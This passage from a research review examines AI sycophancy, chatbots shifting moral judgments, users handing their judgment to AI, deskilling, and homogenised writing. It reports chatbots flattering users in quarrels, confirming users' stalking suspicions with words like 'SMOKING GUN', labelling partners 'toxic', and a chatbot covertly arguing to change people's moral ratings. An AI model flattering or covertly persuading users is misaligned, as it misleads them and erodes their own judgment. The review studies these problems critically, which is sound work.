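The Reddit comparison sets a strict standard for the models because the human rate of support is zero by design, so an adviser who disagreed with the forum even occasionally would look lenient. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a broader objection to the human baselines in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. According to the extracts in Simanaitis (2026), *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argued that highly rated comments from strangers may not reflect real social life, where people flatter each other too.

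Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human baseline fits, since people use the same chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant. They had chosen judges with no stake in the dispute because people often see AI as neutral, and the result held when they used paid online workers instead of Reddit users. They left open whether friends would side with the user more or less often. For value drift, the most relevant baseline is whoever the user would otherwise have asked, because a chatbot that replaces an equally indulgent friend changes little.

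### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects on 2,405 Americans in three experiments. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had blamed the person in their position. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to side with participants about as often as commercial models do, or to disapprove.

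| Experiment | Participants | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare average ratings after a flattering reply and after a disapproving one. The confidence intervals suggest that the live chat shifted people's ratings by about 0.6 standard deviations on being in the right and about 0.25 on repairing the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their own behaviour. In messages they wrote to the other person, 75 percent of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one.

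A warm, human tone made no difference to these effects, and neither did telling people that a person had written the reply. But people who thought the adviser was objective were more affected. Many participants called the flattering model "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. The flattering model was also less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may explain why people became less willing to apologize.

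Cheng and colleagues compared flattery only with disapproval in their experiments because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves, and the results don't show how either group would have felt without any advice.

It is also unclear who was right in the live chats. Reddit users had judged the imagined disputes, but the researchers, like the chatbot, heard only one side of the real ones. Some participants probably had nothing to apologize for. The conflicts were also minor and ambiguous by design, according to a preprint of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). People may be harder to sway on a serious quarrel they have already discussed with friends.

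### Whether flattery pays

Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering model more, and in the live chat they were 13 percent more willing to return to it with similar questions. This gives companies an incentive to keep their models sycophantic. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so if people rate agreement highly, training makes agreement more common. Meng's letter calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of this kind of training. If only one company corrected the problem, it might also lose users to a more agreeable competitor.

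The incentive has limits, though. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Before deciding, some talked to an ordinary chatbot and others to one the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though that last result was weak.

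These findings are compatible, because Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with extra flattery. Users may like about as much validation as they already get. If so, competition would keep sycophancy near its present level. Bad publicity can reduce sycophancy, as in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

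### Newer models

Most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now old. Some newer models are less sycophantic, but sycophancy has not declined steadily across the industry.

Anthropic used an automated grader to look for excessive agreement or praise in the guidance conversations, and found it in 9 percent of them. The rate was 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality. It was also higher when users pushed back against Claude's answer, at 18 percent compared with 9 percent when they didn't. Users pushed back most in conversations about relationships.

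Anthropic then trained new models on invented relationship problems based on the ways users push back. It tested the models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training. The company also evaluated its own product, using one of its own models as the grader.

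Other companies' models have not always improved from one version to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that sycophancy rose from Google's Gemini 2.0 to 2.5, then fell back to about the 2.0 level in Gemini 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend over time.

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight 2026 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where flattery would be a mistake and others where some validation was appropriate. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made them withhold warranted support more often, and about half of these new failures were severe. A company can therefore reduce sycophancy with a sentence or two of instructions, but some users who need sympathy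 will then get a cold answer.

Companies that train models to be friendlier may also make them less accurate and more likely to flatter people. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared models before and after such training, using questions that sometimes included a user's wrong answer. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, however, warmth alone didn't make flattery more influential.

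Test results may also differ from what users see. Researchers often send questions through a developers' interface, while most people use an app or website. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared these two kinds of access in four models, partly by describing the same conflict from each side. A model counts as morally sycophantic if it says both times that the person asking is not at fault.

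### Five minutes of moral persuasion

A chatbot can also steer people away from their own judgment. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Participants rated eight scenarios from 1 (not at all immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promoted a relative who was bad at her job, and in another, a teacher hit a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep.

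Participants rated each scenario, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the scenario again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change their rating without telling participants it was doing so. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

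| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts seem to have lasted and even grown slightly, whereas most effects in earlier sections faded. But the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency if someone had given a rating above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the average anyway, because a person who gives a scenario 8 has often rated it a little higher than she usually would. This effect, called regression to the mean, would look just like persuasion here.

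The control row doesn't rule this out. It combines high ratings that would drift down with low ones that would drift up, so the average would stay about the same whether or not the ratings drifted.

Teng and colleagues address the problem in their supplement by separating the control scenarios that people first rated above 5 from those they rated below 5. Neither set's ratings changed significantly over the few minutes of a conversation, while ratings of the scenarios the chatbot argued about did, so the immediate shift is hard to explain by chance. Memory may have helped keep the control ratings steady, because people who have just talked about cats can repeat the number they gave five minutes earlier. Discussing a scenario may also make an extreme rating more moderate, whichever side the chatbot takes.

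The two-week result is much weaker. Between the end of the first session and the follow-up, the control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly (p = 0.005), while those the chatbot had already lowered hardly changed. Teng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the control ratings were catching up. Showing a lasting effect would require that the ratings the chatbot argued about moved further between the first session and the follow-up than control ratings with a similar starting point. The paper does not report this comparison.

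The lasting effect of persuasion could be substantial or close to zero, because the paper doesn't give the correlation between people's ratings of the same scenario two weeks apart. The average first rating was about 6. If the correlation were 0.5, roughly half of any distance from that average would disappear by chance. An average of 7.48 would then fall to about 6.8, and an average of 3.19 would rise to about 4.6, without any persuasion. These figures are very close to the follow-up results. If the correlation were 0.8, persuasion would still account for about 0.4 points of the fall and 0.9 points of the rise.

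A repeat of the experiment could solve this by choosing the chatbot's direction at random, regardless of the first rating. It would also need more participants, since only 26 contributed to the result on strictness.

Even a lasting shift would not amount to a change in "core moral values", the phrase used in the paper's summary. Someone who becomes more forgiving of one manager may value fairness as much as before. The researchers chose scenarios that people find moderately immoral, which left room for ratings to move in either direction. Average ratings of the four scenarios that the chatbot did not discuss did not change significantly, so the shifts did not clearly spread to other cases. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed little and inconsistently.

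### Entrenchment or convergence

Over the long run, a sycophantic chatbot would strengthen whatever view each user brings, so the average view may stay the same while people move further apart. A directive chatbot that gives everyone its own view would bring users closer to that view and to one another. It could change the average view a good deal, especially if people leave moral judgments to it.

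A chatbot can do both at once, and Conlon and Schwardmann measured the balance. Their participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then decided without a chat, a comparison the quarrel experiments lacked. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a user's leaning than against it, yet it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 SD closer together than they were without a chat. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than having no chat. Of the 249 specialist researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that AI advice would widen the gap.

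This is probably because even a flattering chatbot supplies facts and objections people hadn't considered. Convergence was greater when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments. It was also greater among people who use AI at least weekly, perhaps because they have learned to discount the flattery. Convergence was about as great for moral decisions as for others.

Quarrels may be different from the decision tasks, where the chatbot could work from the same description of the problem whichever way the user was leaning. In a quarrel with a sister, the chatbot has only the user's account of what she said, and she may be giving another chatbot her own version. The user and the sister could each become more certain that the other should apologize.

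Unlike flattery about a rent cap, this would not cancel out across the population. Chatbots that tell everyone in a quarrel they were right push them all towards the same attitude to their own mistakes. Over time, people could come to care less about admitting fault, which is closer to a value than most of the opinions in earlier sections. According to Stanford (2026), Myra Cheng, who led the *Science* study, worries that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations.

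At present rates, the effect on an average user would probably be small. Someone who asks about relationships four times a year would get about one sycophantic answer, going by Anthropic's figure of 25 percent. Suppose that answer makes her 0.25 SD less willing to repair a relationship, and that the shift carries over fully to her next quarrel. Her accumulated shift would level off at about 0.12 SD if 96 percent of a shift survives each week, and at about 0.03 SD if 81 percent does. Under the same assumptions, it would be 13 times as large for someone who has an argument every week and discusses each one with a chatbot. Nobody seems to have followed such people long enough to find out whether they apologize less.

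## Relying on AI to think and judge

Suppose someone takes every quarrel to a chatbot, and each time it summarises both positions fairly and suggests a sensible message to send. Even though the chatbot never takes a side, after two years she may have stopped working out for herself whether she was in the wrong, and she may have become worse at it.

Epistemic dependence means relying on a source for beliefs or judgments that one no longer checks or could no longer reach alone. A person can lose the habit of checking but keep the ability. An accountant who lets software do her own taxes could still find a mistake if she looked, while someone who has never filled in a tax return could not. Persuasion experiments don't measure either kind of loss because they record only a person's final opinion. Two people may give the same answer about a rent cap even though only one could say what would change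 her mind.

Dependence on AI could also make other influences on people's values last longer, even if it doesn't shift those values itself. In the formula from the first section, small shifts add up only if enough of each one survives from week to week. Shifts presumably fade in part because people think again or talk to somebody who disagrees. A person who thinks again with the help of the chatbot that caused the shift loses some of that correction. Nobody has measured this effect.

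### Beliefs, verdicts and scripts

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, made the first large count of how often people hand their judgment to a chatbot. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In their terms, a conversation disempowers a person if it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values. They take their definition of values from Schwartz, so passing preferences do not count as values.

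They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince him that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might get the facts right but lead him to put economic needs first, when he would normally put wildlife first. Or he might have it write his public comment to save time, and the comment then misstates his position.

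The real conversations included examples of all three:

- **Distorted beliefs.** Users suspected that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them, and Claude agreed, with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". It treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof.
- **Value judgments handed over.** Users asked again and again whether they were wrong in a relationship. Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave, without asking what they themselves thought acceptable.
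- **Actions scripted by the AI.** Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Users seem to have sent them nearly unchanged and come back for the next one.

A conversation can count even if Claude's verdict on a partner is fair, because the study measures whether the user left the judging to Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore call what they counted disempowerment *potential*. A Claude model graded each conversation from "none" to "severe". The table combines rates from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it. The last column assumes, as the paper does, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

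| Category | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 76,000 |
| Value judgments handed over | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Actions scripted by the AI | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

The rates for severe cases are rough estimates. More than 95 percent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so this still allows a good deal of error. Moderate cases of scripted action were about 50 times as common as severe ones. If the model had wrongly marked just 1 percent of the moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up about half of the severe count.

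Moderate cases probably matter more than severe ones for drift in a whole population's values. A moderate case of handing over value judgments is one where a user regularly treats the AI as the arbiter of right and wrong, for example by asking whether she is a good person. At the average rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have a moderate or severe case between two and three times a year, and a severe one about once every four years.

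Few people have such conversations at the average rate, though, because the rate varies by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, as did about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which came up in about 40 percent of conversations. Someone who talks to AI every night about a failing marriage may therefore have many more of these conversations than someone who uses it only for programming.

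Some users depended on Claude for nearly everything. Severe reliance appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. In these, people said things like "my brain cannot hold structure alone" or asked whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people who had no working support from family, friends or professionals.

Users asked Claude for verdicts and scripts and seldom argued with what they got. Anthropic emphasises that Claude was not manipulating passive users. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often because they regretted it. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated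 the conversation highly.

In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise. But the people who rate conversations may have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people complain about them, and emotional conversations make up more of the rated sample.

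### Potential and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 percent, users had acted in a way that did not fit their values. Many of them regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." At 100 million conversations a day, these rates come to about 48,000 and 18,000 cases a day.

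In the same sample, the researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment, the category closest to value drift. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because the researchers could confirm one only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. A person whose values have drifted would usually not know it.

The study also has no control group, so it does not show whether chatbots have made people more dependent or have only replaced the friends and astrologers they would otherwise have asked. The data do not link one person's conversations over time, so the researchers could not tell whether anyone had begun to think for herself less. The results describe the users and models of one company, most often Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions so that others could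 repeat the count on different chatbots.

### Learning with an assistant that has the answers

Experiments on practical skills do have control groups. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 experienced programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the control group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

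Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers had it write everything and averaged 39 percent. Four others kept asking it to fix or check their code and averaged 24 percent. Seven asked only about concepts, corrected their own errors and averaged 65 percent, about the same as the people without AI. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the ones who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

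The widest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. In two earlier pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the control group used AI despite being told not to, and clearer warnings did not stop them.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a smaller effect after much less exposure. In their second experiment, 585 people worked through fraction problems, and about half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which was removed without warning before the last three problems. On those three, the AI group solved 71 percent and the control group 77 percent, a difference of 0.20 SD. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the gap in problems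 solved was more than twice as large, and the AI group skipped significantly more. However, in that experiment the researchers had excluded more of the weaker participants from the control group than from the AI group, which probably exaggerated the result.

Most people in the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved only 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as the control group. People who had the AI but never used it solved 89 percent, well above the control group, which had no AI. Leaving the AI unused is unlikely to have taught them fractions, so the groups must have differed in other ways, even though their scores on an easy pretest were similar. The results therefore don't establish that asking for answers is harmful or that asking for hints is harmless.

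Participants had also just lost a helper, and their pay did not depend on their answers. Some may have been annoyed for a few minutes and no less persistent the next day. Longer studies are needed to tell irritation from a lost habit, and Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several that tested people later or taught them for longer. Their results point in different directions:

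| Participants | Help from AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 high-school maths students | GPT-4, free to give solutions | 17% lower exam scores than students without AI |
| Same trial | GPT-4, set to give hints | No detectable difference |
| 120 undergraduates | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
| 211 people in a supervised trial | AI assistant | 0.27 SD higher, mostly still there after a week |

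The maths trial is better evidence than the comparisons among programmers or people solving fractions, because the researchers chose at random who got hints and who got solutions. Both versions used the same model with different instructions, so a company could switch between them cheaply. In the trial with the positive result, the gains went mostly to people who used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their advantage when they no longer had the assistant.

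Making people do more of the thinking does not always help. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, one kind of AI feedback told them what to change and another only prompted them to reflect. The odds that a student revised her work were about three times as high with direct feedback as with reflective prompts. Beginners often did not know what to do with questions about their own thinking.

None of these trials tested moral judgment. Moral judgment may be partly a skill that people learn by handling disputes badly and having to repair them, much as the programmers learned debugging by fixing their own errors. If so, a teenager who has a chatbot settle every quarrel would miss that practice, like the programmers who had AI write all their code. Teenagers and young adults are the most likely to be forming this skill now, and most of those in the Gallup survey had asked AI for advice.

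The most relevant evidence is encouraging. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. These people did the communicating themselves, whereas the AI wrote the messages in the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues. Fan also notes that companies with data on millions of users can see what people ask for but not what they can later do without AI, while the trials that test people without AI have had about a thousand participants at most. There is therefore no estimate of how everyday use affects the abilities of a whole population.

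### Doctors after the AI is switched off

The students and programmers failed to learn something new. The best evidence on whether people lose skills they already have comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel.

A Polish study examined 1,443 procedures that 19 doctors performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterwards. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats this drop as a signal rather than proof, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes, such as different patients or a heavier workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

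A newer Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
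|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the results in the last column did not differ significantly from those in the first for either group. The AI helped beginners while it was on, but they neither learned from it nor lost anything by using it.

Given the margin of error, the Norwegian results for all 13 doctors together are compatible with a fall of up to about 4 percentage points after the AI was withdrawn, but not with the 6-point fall in Poland. The two studies also counted different things. The Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps, which may be the first ones doctors stop noticing. Some of the beginners did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the final phase, so the trial provides little evidence about them individually.

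A longer study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in the procedures they did without AI, while weaker ones did not change significantly. The doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, which may have kept their skills in use. The three studies suggest that experienced people can lose a moderate amount of skill to AI in some settings, but that this loss is neither quick nor inevitable. The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning.

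### The case for relying on a good source

It is normal to rely on books and experts without checking them. Almost everything a person knows about history, medicine or distant countries comes from them, and someone who accepted only what she could verify would know very little. Few people today can navigate by the stars, but Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill like this is not in itself a loss of power, since a driver with satellite navigation gets where she wants to go. They don't object to deference either. Children defer to parents and patients to doctors, often rightly.

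The benefits of dependence can also outweigh a real loss of ability. Suppose a person judges correctly 70 percent of the time alone, and comes to rely on a source that is right 95 percent of the time. Her own accuracy then falls to 50 percent. She will still judge correctly more often than if she had never used the source, as long as it is available at least about 45 percent of the time.

Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 participants. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 people, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the work of reading the scans by 44 percent. Patients could still be better off even if the radiologists' unaided skill declined somewhat over the years.

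People can also rely too little on a good source. In another trial in the same review, doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with it scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. On these cases, the doctors who had it would have done better if they had deferred to it more.

The argument is strongest where somebody can check the answers. A biopsy shows whether a growth was an adenoma, and a driver notices when she arrives at the wrong street. But no test can settle whether a woman should turn down a job abroad to look after her father. The 95 percent in the example has no clear meaning for a question like hers, so she can't learn from a chatbot's record how far to trust it. Even if she is glad of the advice later, that proves little, as with the manipulated convert in the first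 section.

Moral advice can still help. A friend or a chatbot can point out that nobody has asked the father what he wants, and she can see for herself that this matters and decide how much weight to give it. A verdict that she should stay gives her much less to assess, particularly if she has stopped asking for reasons.

### When reliance becomes harmful

Reliance is most dangerous when nobody is able to notice a mistake. Sánchez cites a system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and routine use had not revealed the problem. Experts do not reliably catch errors either. In small or simulated studies, readers of mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and wrong advice misled even doctors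 trained in how AI works.

Relying on AI can also weaken people's ability to check its work. The programmers with AI fell furthest behind in debugging, the skill they would need to find mistakes in AI-written code.

Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, expect routine use of AI to raise people's confidence without making them better informed, so that they verify less and less. They think lower standards could then spread to relatives who never use AI, but they present no data of their own to support this conjecture. They suggest that people make independent checks in proportion to the stakes and wait a while before acting on an important decision. This advice is sensible for a medical decision, but it would leave most everyday questions unchecked because each one matters so little. If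 values drift through everyday use, they would drift through those questions.

A second opinion helps only if its errors are different. Suppose two advisers each overlook something important in one case in 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it in only one case in 400. If both have asked the same model, they may both miss it in one case in 20, and their agreement will make the advice look sounder than it is. When everyone in a community consults a different person, they still get plenty of bad advice, but the advisers contradict one another, and people notice.

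Whoever provides the source may also want something other than what the user wants. A doctor knows more than her patient and controls the prescriptions, so the patient must depend on her. Sharma and colleagues point out that the medical profession responded with ethical training and a duty to respect patients' choices. A calculator needs no such safeguards because nobody gains when it gives one sum rather than another. Chatbots fall between doctors and calculators. The company behind a chatbot usually benefits when people return, and users give higher ratings to conversations in which they hand over their judgment.

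Training on those ratings could make later models encourage dependence. To test whether Anthropic's training would have this effect, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, and had it answer each one 32 times. They then picked answers with a preference model, a system used in training to score replies according to what people tend to prefer. The answers it scored highest were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. So on these prompts, the scoring didn't reward dependence, as raw user ratings might have, but it didn't discourage it either.

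## The same models used by millions: convergence and feedback

A model that leads two advisers into the same mistake can lead millions of people into it too. Whether its small effects on users add up across a population depends on how far the most popular models influence people in the same direction.

### Values in ordinary tasks

Most research on models' values has asked them big moral questions, such as whether to lie or cheat. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave six models 30 ordinary tasks without mentioning values. Each model did every task 100 times, and 100 Americans did each task once.

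Three-quarters of the people paid 11 percent more to buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market instead of a chain store, but most models rarely did. When tipping at a restaurant, people and Google's Gemini gave nearly 20 percent on average, while GPT-3.5 regularly gave less than 10 percent. When dividing a maths class into study groups, people and GPT-4o often spread the strongest students across groups, while the other five models separated students by ability.

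All six models differed significantly from the people on 21 of the 30 tasks. But the models also differed from one another on 27 tasks, often even when the same company had made them, so they were not all pushing users the same way in 2024, when the researchers collected most of the data. Users of any one model would still have received similar answers, though the experiment does not show whether someone who sees a 10 percent tip on her screen tips less the next time.

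In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) examined 308,210 real conversations with Anthropic's Claude that called for judgment, all from one week in February 2025. They had a Claude model label the values in each reply. They counted any consideration that seemed to guide a reply as a value, so the term covers much more than principles like fairness. The most common of the 3,307 values were mostly those expected of a good office assistant: helpfulness (in 23.4 percent of conversations), professionalism (22.9 percent) and transparency (17.4 percent).

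Claude often echoed the values users expressed, for example by emphasizing authenticity when a user appealed to it. It strongly resisted users' values in only 3.0 percent of conversations, typically when a request was likely to break Anthropic's rules. Echoing users' values would preserve the differences between users.

AI is more likely to push users in the same direction through values it raises on particular subjects. When users asked for relationship advice, for example, Claude was unusually likely to bring up "healthy boundaries". Someone deciding whether to look after her father could think about boundaries, duty or gratitude. If millions of people hear mainly about boundaries, they might come to give duty less weight, though nobody has tested this.

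Different companies' models may also share some leanings. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes an opinion piece in which Yalda Daryani and colleagues reviewed earlier studies. They concluded that models tend to favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community, partly because English-language text from the West dominates their training data.

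### Writing with the same assistant

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested how a model's Western leaning affects people's writing. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: three about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 of the participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The researchers did not ask the model for American suggestions, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

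Researchers measure how alike two texts are by converting each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculating how closely the lists match. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations (SD). Texts also became more alike within each country, by 0.26 SD in India and 0.33 SD in the United States.

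The Indian writers seem to have moved further than the Americans. Using AI brought the Indians' texts 0.22 SD closer to those of Americans writing alone, but brought the Americans' texts only 0.12 SD closer to those of Indians writing alone. A simple program correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6 percent of the texts written without AI and 83.5 percent of those written with it. For the emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, not much better than guessing.

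Indians writing about Diwali without AI often described the worship of particular gods, while those using AI tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The texts written with AI lost detail, but someone who accepts a bland phrase about her festival may celebrate it exactly as before. After writing, participants also answered a short version of Schwartz's survey of values, which the researchers used to check that the two countries differed. Comparing the answers of people who had and had not used AI would directly test whether using it had shifted their values. But with about 30 people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, far larger than anyone would expect from writing four short texts.

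People may be able to resist some of this. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 149 Indians and Americans, who all wrote with an AI assistant. Some first saw charts of how GPT-4o had answered 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs about subjects such as the importance of work and religion. The share of the text that came from the AI was about 20 percent lower on average among people who had seen a chart. People whose answers were further from GPT-4o's also relied on it less, which would limit an assistant's influence on the people who differ from it most.

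The reduction was clear only in the group that saw the chart without answering the questions first. AI wrote 24 percent of that group's text, compared with 36 percent in the group that saw no chart, and the average similarity of the essays was 0.462, compared with 0.531. The other two groups that saw a chart wrote essays that were more alike (0.581 and 0.596) than those of the group that saw none. These two groups and the group without a chart had all answered the questions before writing, so the timing of the survey may explain part of the result.

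People who use fewer of an assistant's words may not be less influenced by it. In experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warning people that an assistant was biased did not reduce how much their attitudes changed.

### Whether whole websites are becoming more alike

In a well-known experiment by Doshi and Hauser, short stories by people who had received one idea from AI were 0.56 SD more similar to one another than stories by people who had received none. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, recalculated this difference with three other kinds of embedding, and the effect remained each time, at 0.29 to 0.50 SD.

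Claims about convergence on whole websites have held up less well. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives on one Reddit forum began to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. When Liu and Shu re-examined 6.06 million comments, they found that the similarity score depended heavily on length. They replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, which removed the original content, and still reproduced 81 percent of the difference between conservatives and liberals. The same test on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange showed that length fully accounted for the apparent convergence of technical answers after ChatGPT's release.

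AI help makes texts more alike in controlled experiments, but there is little sound evidence yet that it has done so across a whole website. After correcting for length, Liu and Shu found that left-wing and right-wing users of two political forums came to write more alike between 2019 and 2022, but that the trend stopped before ChatGPT was released.

### How feedback could narrow views

The similarity in these experiments came from one model advising many people at once. A feedback loop could make it grow from one model to the next:

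1. People take some of their wording, facts or judgments from a model.
2. They publish texts and rate the model's answers, partly on the basis of what they took from it.
3. A company trains its next model on those texts and ratings, as if they were independent evidence of what people think.
4. The new model gives popular views more often and rare ones less often.
5. Users hear their own views from a source they take to be independent, and become more confident in them.

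The experiments in earlier sections support the first step, and companies do train models on people's writing and ratings. It is much less certain that variety shrinks with each round, because people also learn from friends, experience and events. Two groups of researchers have built mathematical models to find out when the loop would outweigh these influences.

### A model of users and their assistants

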